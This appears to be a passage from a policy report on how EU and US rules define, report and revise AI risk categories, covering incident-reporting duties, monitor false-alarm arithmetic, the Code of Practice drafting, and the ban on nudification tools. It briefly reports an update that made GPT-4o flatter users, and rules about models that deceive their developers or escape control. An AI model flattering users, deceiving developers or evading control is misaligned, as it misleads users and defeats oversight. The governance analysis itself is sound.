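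A tester who thought that GPT-4o "felt" wrong would probably have had little protection under either law for taking that concern outside the company, because the tester could not have pointed to a catastrophe or a breach. Protecting every hunch would be hard to administer, and companies have a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased products confidential. Protecting staff who confidentially report a documented safety concern to a regulator seems a reasonable compromise, whether or not the harm fits a named risk category.

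### Incident reports

The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the two state laws each require developers to report certain incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the Code's procedure. After its first report, a developer sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports include the chain of events, the model's part in them and a root cause analysis. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

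| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights duties | 2 days for infrastructure or widespread breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| Code of Practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Similar harms, expressly including mental health, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
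| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, on a model close to California's | 72 hours |

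The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has a start date of 2 August 2026. It covers high-risk systems, but legislators have postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, so probably no provider has to report under it yet. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 leaves out general-purpose models, which have a separate reporting duty under Article 55.

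California defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it must involve a listed type of model behavior, such as helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping control.

### Whether the definitions would catch a new kind of harm

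The GPT-4o update is a useful test case, though it predates the Code and both state laws. Article 73 would probably not have applied, because a general chat assistant is not high-risk unless its provider presents it for a listed use. The state laws would not have applied either, because flattery is not on California's list of dangers and no weights were stolen. Under the Code, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report if it had learned that the update had seriously harmed someone's mental health. But it withdrew the update within days, when it had alarming screenshots and no confirmed injury, so it might well have reported nothing.

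The European definitions are better at catching new causes of familiar harms because they cover death or serious harm that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, however it does so. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the draft guidance counts "unexpected behaviors" among possible incidents or malfunctions. Providers still have to report these only if they lead to a listed result. A harm that is itself new, such as millions of people slowly losing the habit of asking friends for advice, would go unreported under all four rules.

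DLA Piper (2025) reports wide criticism from industry that many of the broad European terms are vague or undefined, which makes it hard to build a reporting procedure around them. Broadening them further would make this worse. Regulators could instead add a simple rule that does not depend on harm, requiring developers to send a short confidential notice whenever they make an emergency rollback, remove a feature or shut down a released model for safety reasons. This rule would have required a notice from OpenAI for its rollback on 28 April 2025.

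Some companies might delay a rollback to avoid the notice. Limiting the notice to a page and making clear that it is not an admission of fault would reduce that temptation. The Commission already considers that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

### How many false alarms to accept

A monitor for a rare harm will produce mostly false alarms even if it is accurate. Let *p* be the share of messages that are real cases, *s* the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of other messages that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are correct, *V*, is:

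*V* = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a monitor flagged 99 per cent of these messages and only 1 per cent of others, about 1 in 100 of its alerts would be correct. Even if it wrongly flagged just 1 message in 10,000, half its alerts would be false. O'Brien and colleagues warn that people who see too many false alarms start to ignore them. They suggest grading alerts from gentle to urgent, using mild corrections readily and reserving shutdown for strong evidence.

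The same reasoning gives a rough rule for when to act. If *C* is the cost of a correction that turns out to be unnecessary, and *H* is the net harm that it would prevent if the danger is real, acting is worthwhile when the probability *q* that the danger is real satisfies:

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose an unnecessary rollback costs $1 million, an unnecessary shutdown costs $40 million, and either would prevent $20 million of harm. The developer should roll back if the probability of harm is at least about 5 per cent, but shut down only if it is above 67 per cent. If the possible harm were $4 billion and only a shutdown would prevent it, a probability of 1 per cent would be enough. Nobody can estimate the size of a harm well before it has been identified, but a cheap correction that staff can reverse the next day needs little evidence, and a developer can make it while looking for more.

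| Step | Foreseen risk | Unforeseen risk | Cost of a false alarm, and how cautious to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Scheduled tests for a named ability | Complaints, changes in use, testers' doubts, outside reports | Staff time; investigate readily, but grade the alerts |
| Contain | Safeguards prepared for the threshold | Rollback, access limits or removal of a feature | Some hours of worse service; act on modest evidence |
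| Shut down | The safeguards fail or are not ready | Milder steps fail, or the possible harm is catastrophic | Dependent products stop; demand strong evidence unless lives are at stake |
| Notify | The authority and deadline that the law sets | The same, with a short notice of any emergency correction and direct messages to people at risk | A little paperwork and worry; notify early |
| Diagnose and correct | Compare with the expected path to harm, then repeat the existing test | Test recent changes separately and together, then build a new test from the failure | A longer outage; restore service in stages |
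| Decide on a category | Check that the current category still fits | Add a test first, and a category if the harm recurs elsewhere and no duty covers it | Years of unnecessary duties; wait for evidence from more than one company |

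## Bringing together the people who revise the categories

OpenAI could decide by itself to add a test for emotional reliance, but a new legal category binds companies that did not write it and protects people who may never hear of it. Somebody, usually a regulator, has to bring both groups together with the officials who will decide. The choices this convenor makes before the discussion starts can settle much of the result.

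### What the convenor decides

In 2025 an EU member state asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should count as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). If the Commission convened a group to advise on this, it would first have to decide how to word the question. Asking "Is the current list adequate?" encourages busy people to leave the list unchanged, while "Should the list include therapy chatbots?" produces only a count of yeses and noes. Asking which harms users have suffered, and which existing duty should have prevented them, takes longer but gives officials an answer they can use.

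An open invitation would mostly attract organisations that already keep up with AI law and can spare someone to reply. It would probably miss psychiatric nurses and people who had relied on a chatbot during a crisis, so the convenor would have to recruit them directly. The convenor also has to choose who writes the first draft. That person has an advantage because everyone else must then argue for changes. Chatbot companies should therefore not write it, but the drafters would need to ask them what their products can do.

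The companies would also hold the best evidence, their conversation logs. If only the drafters see a company's summary of its logs, the other members cannot challenge it. An independent researcher could examine the confidential data and report to the whole group.

The members will probably still disagree at the end, so the final text should record who disagreed and why. If it contains only what everyone accepted, it leaves out the question officials most need to decide.

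Officials should also promise in advance to answer each main recommendation or objection in writing. A dispute over the Code of Practice shows why. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seemed to excuse providers, in some circumstances, from recording energy use that the Act requires them to document. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The drafters had already finished their work, so nobody was responsible for answering an objection to one clause. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to clarify its position.

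### Drafting the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the AI Act entered into force. The European Commission held an online opening meeting on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. Thirteen outside experts wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The participants commented on each draft in meetings and in writing.

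The chairs received 427 submissions before they started drafting, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They had only a few weeks to revise the first draft in response to comments, and they acknowledge in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that this led them to concentrate on clarifications and missing details.

*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a European Policy Centre policy brief, traces the main changes across the four versions.

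| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Listed six systemic risks and proposed copyright rules |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Split the list into systemic risks and "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Weakened the second group further, made concessions to developers on copyright and dropped numerical performance indicators |
| Final text, July 2025 | Abandoned the two groups, removed whistleblower protections and kept external evaluation of models |

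Large-scale discrimination shows how much these changes could matter. It was on the compulsory list until the third draft moved it to the optional one. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act then protested that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. The final text removed the optional list but did not make discrimination compulsory again. It kept some protection for whistleblowers by including a promise not to retaliate against them.

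The Code came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed on 1 August that it was adequate, one day before the duties it explains began to apply. Rejecting it so close to the deadline would have been hard, because companies would have had duties but no agreed way to show that they were meeting them.

### Complaints about access

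Two campaign groups that oppose corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting in early 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes separate workshops where model developers met the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the invited firms. About 350 other organisations could not attend. Participants told the investigators that the AI Office had promised to share the minutes but did not.

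In the larger meetings, participants typed questions into an online tool and voted for one another's. The AI Office normally took the top ten questions, and participants could not unmute themselves. But the European Commission says participants could give spoken feedback and question the chairs. Both accounts may be accurate, because participants could apply for speaking slots. The campaign groups say, however, that the deadline for applying sometimes passed before participants had seen the document under discussion.

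*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. His reply is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's own plan for the last round, which offered dedicated workshops to model developers and member states. The chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations, and did so after the third draft came out. One participant said the organisers told those at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

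A better defence is that developers know which measures they can carry out, and that the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise on those grounds. Google made the opposite complaint, that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but the campaigners were right that developers got time alone with the drafters, which probably matters more. Separate technical meetings would be easier to defend if the AI Office had published the minutes and held the civil society workshop before the second draft.

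The two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants the AI Office had hired to support the drafting, Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. The groups point out in Kroet (2025), *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, that Wavestone was helping Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies, and that Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

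Much of the consultants' work was administrative, such as preparing meetings, but insiders said the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The drafters had a few weeks to read more than 300 submissions, so they may have depended on the summaries. Nobody has shown that the consultants slanted any of them. Publishing every submission next to its summary would have let participants check the summaries for accuracy.

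Developers had another advantage that did not depend on the meeting schedule. The Code is voluntary, so it would have been worth little if the main companies had refused to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, a threat that a patients' group could not make because it would not be a signatory. The threat had limits, because the Commission could impose common rules if the Code proved inadequate (European Commission, 2024). By late 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, and xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter, but it did not list Meta.

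Torchio and Goodger are less critical than the campaigners. They think the Commission mostly managed an inclusive process well, although experts in the working groups reported a distinct loss of transparency from around the third draft. Their assessment seems fair, since the process was most open at the beginning, when little was fixed, and least open when the drafters were settling the disputed clauses.

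### Who answered the 2025 consultation

The Commission ran a separate public consultation on high-risk AI from 6 June to 18 July 2025. It received 547 responses, 409 of them from organisations. The European Commission gives this breakdown:

| Respondent | Responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 150 | 27% |
| Associations | 93 | 17% |
| Other organisations | 81 | 15% |
| Civil society organisations | 56 | 10% |
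| Research institutes, universities and think tanks | 24 | 4% |
| Consumer organisations | 5 | 1% |
| Individuals | 138 | 25% |

There were thirty companies for every consumer organisation. The individuals included 34 self-described providers of an AI system, 13 self-described deployers and 28 academics, so they were not simply members of the public either. A job applicant rejected by a recruitment system could have replied, but only if they knew that the system existed, that the law had a category for it and that the Commission was asking about it.

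These figures help show who is missing, but they are weak evidence of what Europeans want or which side has the better case. A consumer federation representing dozens of national groups counts once, and so does a start-up with four staff. A large company can reply directly and again through several trade associations. Separate replies may also contain the same argument. During the drafting of the Code, Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for discrimination to become an optional risk, so a count of letters would have included the same request twice.

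The Commission grouped people who skipped the question about the high-risk list with those who said the list was adequate, which makes the totals even harder to interpret. About 20 per cent of respondents, or roughly 109 people, suggested additions or extensions. If 300 of the 547 respondents had skipped the question, those 109 would be 44 per cent of the people who answered it, and the same replies would look like a serious division of opinion. The Commission's breakdown does not include the number of people who skipped the question.

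Respondents could easily have skipped the question for other reasons too. The consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, and many respondents presumably wanted to know whether their own product was covered. The Commission should report skipped answers separately. It would also learn more by sorting replies by argument and noting which arguments came with evidence. Officials could learn more from one tenants' group with 40 documented refusals by a screening tool than from 40 letters that call the tool unfair.

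### The standing bodies

New harms continue to emerge after a consultation of a few weeks has closed. The AI Act therefore provides for permanent advisory bodies, and the companies that signed the Code have their own forum. These groups differ considerably in what work they can start without being asked.

| Body | Members | What it can start | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board | One representative for each member state | Opinions and recommendations on applying and reviewing the Act | Met four times by 18 November; confirmed a second code, on labelling AI-generated content |
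| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | A formal alert about a model; a request that the Commission demand information from a provider | Appointed on 1 June; held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October |
| Advisory Forum | 174 members from industry, civil society and academia, plus five permanent bodies | Very little, because it gives opinions when the Board or the Commission asks | Appointed on 1 June; first met on 19 June |
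| Signatory Taskforce | Companies that signed the Code, with the AI Office in the chair | Discussion of how to apply the Code, but no change to the law | Discussed monitoring after release and safety clauses that refer to competitors, in July |

The Scientific Panel has the strongest powers. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a simple majority of its members can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert allows the Commission to demand documents, test the model and designate it as a systemic-risk model. A request for information from a provider needs the support of a third of the 60 members, and the AI Office may refuse it.

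According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's 11-day pause had ended the week before. It is unclear whether the panel has issued an alert about any model.

Four of the panel's members, including Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, had also been chairs or vice-chairs for the Code. Their experience is valuable and rare, but it also means that some of the experts advising on enforcing the systemic-risk rules helped to write the accepted way of complying with them. The panel publishes its members' declarations of interest, which address financial ties better than attachment to one's own work.

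The panel may partly fill a gap that the Code's safety chairs described in a closing statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that AI Office staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was nobody's job to watch the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a permanent foresight unit. The panel's sixty experts can raise an alarm, but because they have other jobs, they are a poor substitute for staff who read test results every day.

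The Advisory Forum is the broadest body and the weakest. The European Commission chose its members from more than 700 applicants. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission had still not announced the result seven months later. ECNL (2026), a non-profit legal centre that works on civic freedoms, joined other organisations and researchers in a letter asking for an explanation. The members took their seats in June 2026, after the Commission had published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems and weeks before the amended Act became law.

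ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) objects that only 36 of the Forum's 174 members, about a fifth, represent registered non-profits. ECNL has an interest in this, since one of its staff is a member. A fifth is still about twice the share that civil society and consumer groups had in the consultation, although the two counts define their groups differently. The Forum also cannot choose its own subjects, which seems a more serious limit than how its seats are divided. In July it had not yet settled its rules of procedure. Those rules could let members propose a question if a quarter of them support it, and the Commission could promise to answer within two months.

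The Taskforce has no formal power over the categories, but its members hear early how the AI Office reads the Code. In July, the Office gave advice on clauses that refer to competitors, in effect interpreting a safety rule in front of the companies it applies to. Inviting a few Forum members as observers would take little effort.

### Anonymous rounds of experts

Experts in a meeting can defer to the most famous person there. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to prevent this. Each expert answers the same questions privately. The organisers then send everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their own answers. After two or more rounds, the organisers report how far the group agrees.

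In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) used the method to decide what doctors should report about clinical trials of AI. They began with 29 candidate items, which 103 people, including clinicians, computer scientists, regulators and patients, rated in a two-stage survey. A group of 31 then met for two days to settle the list, and 34 people tried out the checklist. The result, CONSORT-AI, added 14 items to an existing checklist for trials. One new item is to state the version of the algorithm, which matters for any product whose maker keeps updating it.

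CONSORT-AI influenced medical publishing more than law, but its effect even on publishing is hard to isolate. Martindale and colleagues (2024) examined 65 later trials in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines*. The typical trial reported 90 per cent of the items, but only ten trials mentioned using the checklist, and three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Researchers often left out the version of the algorithm, which is one of the checklist's items.

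Agreement in a Delphi study can also mislead. People may move towards the average because they are tired of defending an unusual view, and those who disagree most may drop out. The organisers should publish the spread of answers in every round and the reasons given by people who kept their original answers. The Scientific Panel could try a Delphi study before voting on an alert. Its members could privately estimate the chance that a model poses a serious risk, read one another's anonymous reasons and estimate again. If half of them still said 5 per cent and the other half said 60 per cent, the AI Office would learn more from that split than from a narrow vote.

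### Citizens who hear evidence

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery, usually with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and similar traits. The members hear and question witnesses, deliberate and make recommendations. A citizens' jury is a smaller version. Quotas matter a good deal at that size, because a minority that makes up 5 per cent of the population has about a 40 per cent chance of having no members in a purely random group of 18.

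In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), worked with health researchers on two such juries about AI. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors compared three imaginary systems, where greater accuracy came with less explanation, and chose one for each of four uses. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

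The jurors had sensible reasons for valuing accuracy over explanation in medical cases, even though many professionals would have expected patients to insist on an explanation. A stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly, whereas a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to improve the next application or challenge a biased decision. Defining a risk category requires this kind of judgement, because no measurement can determine how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

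The juries had a modest but visible effect on policy. The ICO drew on them for its 2020 guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, in which the two bodies advise organisations to fit their explanations to the setting. The guidance is not binding, and the ICO also consulted industry, so nobody can say how much difference the juries made. Unlike many public dialogues, though, the juries reported to a regulator that was waiting for their answer while it wrote its guidance.

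The organisers' framing also limited what the jurors could conclude. They had to accept that a more accurate system would explain less, which is not true of every system, and that the stated accuracy was correct. A jury considering a general-purpose assistant would need to hear that the assistant's error rate for a particular use may be unknown. Otherwise the jurors might give up explanations in return for accuracy that nobody has measured.

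### Matching the format to the question

Assessing the therapy chatbots would take more than one of these formats. Tests and clinical studies can show whether a chatbot encourages delusions, and how often. A Delphi panel is useful for questions that studies haven't yet answered, such as how many users might become dependent on a product that has been on sale for six months. The panel should include clinicians who see such patients as well as AI researchers.

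A citizens' assembly could then consider what the law should do with those estimates. Suppose a chatbot comforts a thousand lonely people and makes ten of them much worse. Clinicians can help establish the numbers, but they have no special authority to decide whether adults should be free to take that risk. An assembly is too slow and expensive for each new product, so the convenor should use one only for a choice that affects a whole category.

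To find out whether a duty is workable, the convenor needs a working group that includes the companies that would carry it out, the clinics that would use the product, and someone able to contradict both. An open consultation is good for finding uses that officials have overlooked, because anyone can send in a case, but it is a bad way to take a vote. In an emergency, the Scientific Panel's alert is the only EU procedure discussed here that gives a few worried experts a clear way to prompt action on a particular model.

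### Capture, token consultation and delay

Capture means that companies have gained control over what the rules that apply to them require. One way to look for it is to compare successive drafts with the private submissions. Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to be removed from the compulsory list, and the next draft removed it. That is a warning sign but not proof, because the companies also had a legal argument. Much simpler systems can discriminate, so discrimination may not meet the Act's test for a systemic risk. The drafters could have answered the suspicion by publishing their reasons for the change. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted, since the final Code kept external evaluation.

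Consultation is token when participants can no longer change anything that matters, and participant numbers don't show much about whether they can. The AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and 1,600 written responses in a farewell message reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Participants would learn more from a list of the main objections, with the change each one produced or the reason for rejecting it. Meeting dates are also informative, because participants in a workshop held after the last full draft can correct wording but are too late to reconsider which risks belong on the list.

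Some organisations respond by leaving, as Reporters Without Borders did during the drafting of the Code. Others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them. Leaving denies the organisers an endorsement, but it also removes a critic from the discussions. A convenor could make staying more attractive by letting participants attach a dissent to the final document.

Delay is easier to document because the dates are public. The Advisory Forum started nine months after its applications closed, and the rules kept changing in the meantime. A delay can also leave less time for later steps. The third draft of the Code arrived nearly a month late, and participants then had less than three weeks to comment. A company with a large policy team can manage that, but a charity with one person working on the subject may not have time to finish reading the draft.

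Before adopting its guidelines on high-risk systems, the Commission could still repair some of the damage by asking the Forum for an opinion on general-purpose assistants and publishing the reply.

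## Changing the categories in law and policy

Under the AI Act, how hard it is to change a category depends on the kind of change. The Commission can reinterpret a listed use on its own, but it can add a use to the list only if Parliament and the Council do not object, and a new prohibition requires a new law.

### Guidelines, delegated acts and legislation

Guidelines are the quickest tool because the Commission can publish and revise them by itself. They can clarify whether a listed use covers a particular product, but they cannot add a new use to the list.

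The European Commission needs a delegated act under Article 7 of the EU AI Act to add, reword or remove uses in Annex III. The Commission describes two conditions for adding a use. The system must be meant for one of the eight areas already in the annex, and it must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses listed there. The Commission must consider, among other things, how widely people are likely to use the system, what data it processes and how much harm it has done or could do.

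The Commission could, for example, add software that scores prospective tenants for landlords. The closest area is essential services, where credit scoring is already listed. The Commission could argue that wrongly refusing someone a flat is at least as harmful as wrongly refusing them a loan, and about as likely. It would then adopt a delegated act adding the software and notify Parliament and the Council. Under the European Union's amended text, they have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the addition becomes law.

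The equal-risk test is vague because the listed uses differ a good deal in how dangerous they are. Whether a scoring tool qualifies depends largely on which use it is compared with. The Commission has some discretion, and says it looks for a demonstrable risk rather than just novelty or public concern. But the Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only high-risk systems and the most capable models, so evidence is likely to be thinnest for the unlisted systems that someone might want to add.

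A delegated act cannot create a ninth area or ban anything. For either, Parliament and the Council have to pass a law.

The Act also sets deadlines for reviewing its categories. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, a web copy of the review clause, the Commission must assess the listed uses and the prohibitions every year. It must review the area headings less often, by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. Nothing in the clause stops the Commission from proposing an amendment sooner.

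### The first annual review

The first yearly review was due in August 2025. In June 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* that the Commission had postponed the review because the rules on general-purpose models were more urgent. The finished document is dated 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

The Commission first consulted the member states, through subgroups of the AI Board in May and June 2025. Most of those present saw no need to change the prohibitions, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many took the same view of Annex III, seven of them in writing. They argued mainly that the rules had barely begun to apply, so there was no experience to learn from. The Commission then drew on the public consultation of summer 2025, in which slightly more than 10 per cent of respondents proposed new prohibitions.

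The third source was the OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to collect reports, mostly from the media. It held 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. Commission staff sorted them into six groups:

- **Outside the Act, or covered by other EU law (almost half):** for example, privacy breaches, copyright disputes and military uses.
- **AI in regulated products (about 10 per cent):** mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles.
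- **Transparency (no figure given):** deepfakes without a label.
- **Hypothetical risks (no figure given):** reports of dangers that had not yet harmed anyone.
- **Prohibited practices (about 20 per cent):** incidents that an existing ban might cover, or that might justify a new one.
- **Annex III areas (about 10 per cent):** incidents in fields such as policing, border control and education.

The staff examined only the last two groups closely, which together made up around 30 per cent of the total (roughly 1,100 incidents). Existing bans seemed to cover some of them, such as emotion recognition at work. Others had too little information to judge. A few failed the equal-risk test. Cameras that catch traffic offences, for instance, mostly lead to administrative penalties, which the Commission considers less intrusive than the consequences of a criminal investigation.

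As in the earlier studies of incident databases, sorting harms into predefined groups makes a new kind of harm easy to miss. Staff who came across one would probably have put it in the first group, and nobody would have looked at it again. Because this part of the review excluded hypothetical risks, it also could not support listing a danger before it had hurt someone.

The Commission acknowledges other limits. The monitor's summaries are short and many incidents happened outside Europe, so the review often uses phrases like "substantial part" instead of numbers. This is more honest than giving falsely precise figures, but it leaves outsiders unable to check how the incidents were sorted. Publishing the list of incidents with the group assigned to each would fix this with little effort.

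### What the Commission flagged

The review produced a long list of systems to watch. These are the main ones:

| System | Who raised it | The Commission's response |
|---|---|---|
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Stakeholders; incident analysis | No existing ban covers it; a potential gap |
| Self-help and companion chatbots | One member state; stakeholders | Monitor closely and collect evidence |
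| AI for scams and financial fraud | Stakeholders; incident analysis | Existing bans may apply if the financial harm is significant |
| Political disinformation | Incident analysis | Other laws cover part of it; guidelines to clarify the rest |
| Addictive design and manipulative interfaces | Stakeholders | Existing bans probably cover the worst cases; monitor |
| Emotion recognition in migration | Stakeholders | No evidence that the high-risk duties are too weak; consider further |
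| Tenant screening, access to utilities, other kinds of insurance | Stakeholders | Clarify some in guidelines; collect data on harm |
| Debt collection | Stakeholders | Monitor how widely companies use it |
| Decisions on driving, firearms and explosives permits | One member state | Scant evidence so far; monitor |
| AI that develops or spreads malware | One member state | Other EU laws seem sufficient; monitor |

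The Commission proposed no change to either list. Its main reason, which the member states had also given a year earlier, was that it was too soon to know how the rules worked. This was fair for the high-risk duties, but legislators then postponed those duties, so no review before 2028 can draw on experience with them.

The next yearly assessment is due in 2026. Before then, the Commission planned to coordinate monitoring with national authorities, paying particular attention to the flagged systems. This monitoring could produce better evidence than press reports if the authorities have been set up and have the staff to do it.

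### Why self-help chatbots fit nowhere

Suppose a company sells an app that chats with anxious people and suggests ways to calm down. If the company markets the app as a treatment for anxiety disorder, it is probably a medical device, subject to strict rules. If the app reads emotions from the user's face or voice, it may be high-risk as an emotion recognition system. If it manipulates users or exploits their vulnerability in a seriously harmful way, an existing prohibition may apply.

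An ordinary wellbeing app does none of these things. Its provider has to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and data protection law still applies, but the product doesn't match any use listed in Annex III. The nearest area is again essential services, but the uses listed there mostly concern who gets a benefit, a loan or an ambulance, and only a strained reading would include conversations with a wellbeing app.

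So even if the Commission decided tomorrow that these apps were more dangerous than credit scoring, it probably could not list them by delegated act. Listing them would require a law that adds a new area heading. The Commission left area headings out of the 2026 review because it does not have to examine them until August 2028. If it proposed a law then and legislators passed it in under eight months, as they did with the July 2026 amendment, the change would arrive in spring 2029. If the law took as long as the original Act, which needed more than three years from proposal to entry into force, the change would arrive in late 2031, and companies would still need time to comply.

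The Commission's preference for more evidence is defensible, since some of these apps may help more people than they harm. But it could review the area headings while it collects that evidence. Incident analysis is unlikely to make the Commission act, because the chatbots were raised by a member state and in the consultation, and are not among the problems staff identified from incidents.

### Intimate images, from the first harms to the ban

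One gap did lead to a new rule. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), tools that digitally undress people became popular in 2017, seven years before the AI Act. The main steps after that were as follows.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Most member states consulted see no need to change the prohibitions |
| August 2025 | The Commission misses the deadline for the first annual review |
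| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, the package that amends the Act, without a ban on such tools |
| Late December 2025 | xAI adds image editing to its chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X |
| January 2026 | 57 members of the European Parliament call for a ban, and the Commission opens an investigation of X |
| 10–11 March 2026 | The Council adds a ban to its negotiating position, and political groups in Parliament agree on one |
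| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council reach a political agreement |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission completes the first annual review |
| 8 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 is adopted; it enters into force on 27 July |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

Grok users began making realistic sexual images of women and girls within days of the update. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) gives an estimate by the Paris non-profit AI Forensics of at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January. Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026) gives the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualised images in less than two weeks. Per day, the second estimate is dozens of times the first, which is too large a gap to rely on either. Even the lower estimate is more abusive images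 than a person with photo-editing software could make in that time.

The Commission was slow to support a ban on AI nudification apps. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince* reports that its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told members of Parliament in writing that existing laws were sufficient to ensure a degree of compliance. Yet European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU’s struggle for more safety online* quotes her as saying that the Commission was considering a ban. Parliament also hesitated, and its lead negotiators left the ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

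National governments and other members of Parliament applied pressure. France and Spain championed the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package without it. In March, in a reply to members of Parliament, the Commission confirmed that the Act did not ban such systems, even those that generate child sexual abuse material. The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026) quotes the reply, which contained the review's main finding two months before the review came out.

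Parliament and the Council agreed how to close the "potential regulatory gap" 13 days before the Commission's review noted it. The review's incident data stopped in May 2025, and stakeholders had raised the issue of nude deepfakes by that July, so if the Commission had published on time, it could have recorded the gap four months before Grok's update. It is doubtful whether anyone would have acted, since most member states had just said that the list was fine.

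The speed was also partly luck. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) shows that the 57 members made their demand in mid-January, when a bill to amend the Act was already under consideration for unrelated reasons. Supporters could add a few paragraphs to that bill. If the scandal had broken a year later, the Commission would have had to draft a separate proposal first.

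### A prohibition that reaches beyond intended purpose

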